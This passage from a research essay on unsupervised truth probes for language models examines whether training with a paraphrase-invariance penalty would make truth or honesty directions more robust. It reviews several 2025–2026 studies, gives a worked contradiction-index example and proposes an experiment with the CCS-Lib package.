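Some later results suggest that truth features already vary little between paraphrases. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth directions were more consistent between statements and their negations in more capable models, although negation is a different test from paraphrasing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) ran Qwen2-7B on five versions of correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions. In a subspace chosen with labels to separate correct from incorrect answers, the variance between them was 17 times the variance between versions. A penalty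 would hardly affect a truth feature like this. But most of the versions only added an opening such as "To be precise" to the same answer, and using labels to choose the subspace favours the variance between correct and incorrect answers.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested real rewordings and found much less agreement. It examined a labelled "honesty direction" in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions. Replacing words, restructuring sentences and translating questions into another language and back all had about the same effect. Larger models did not do consistently better. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 0.53 and Pythia-1.4B about 0.55. The direction evidently depended on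 the original questions, so an invariance penalty might have excluded it. Only a further experiment could show whether training with the penalty would have found a direction that works across paraphrases.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared label-free truth probes with and without an invariance penalty. Canavan and colleagues explicitly leave more sophisticated consistency properties than those of CCS to others. Sadiekh and colleagues measure a related kind of consistency, but only after training with the ordinary CCS loss. Their contradiction index is high when a probe accepts or rejects both of two opposed statements. If the probe gives "yes" a score of 0.92 for one statement and 0.14 for the other, and "no" scores of 0.08 and 0.86, the index is

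$$0.92 \times 0.14 + 0.08 \times 0.86 \approx 0.20.$$

If the "yes" scores are 0.85 and 0.88 and the "no" scores are 0.15 and 0.12, the index rises to 0.77. An experimenter could turn such a measure into a penalty, but the study uses the index only to evaluate models. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains for agreement between prompt variants without labels, but it trains the language model rather than a probe.

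Software for a direct test already exists. The default probe in Laurito and colleagues' CCS-Lib package is VINC, an earlier version of the method without the supervision term. An experimenter could redraw Alice's opinion for every paraphrase of a review, train the probe with several values of $\beta$, including zero, and score each paraphrase separately. Repeating this on models of different sizes would test EleutherAI's expectation about more capable models.
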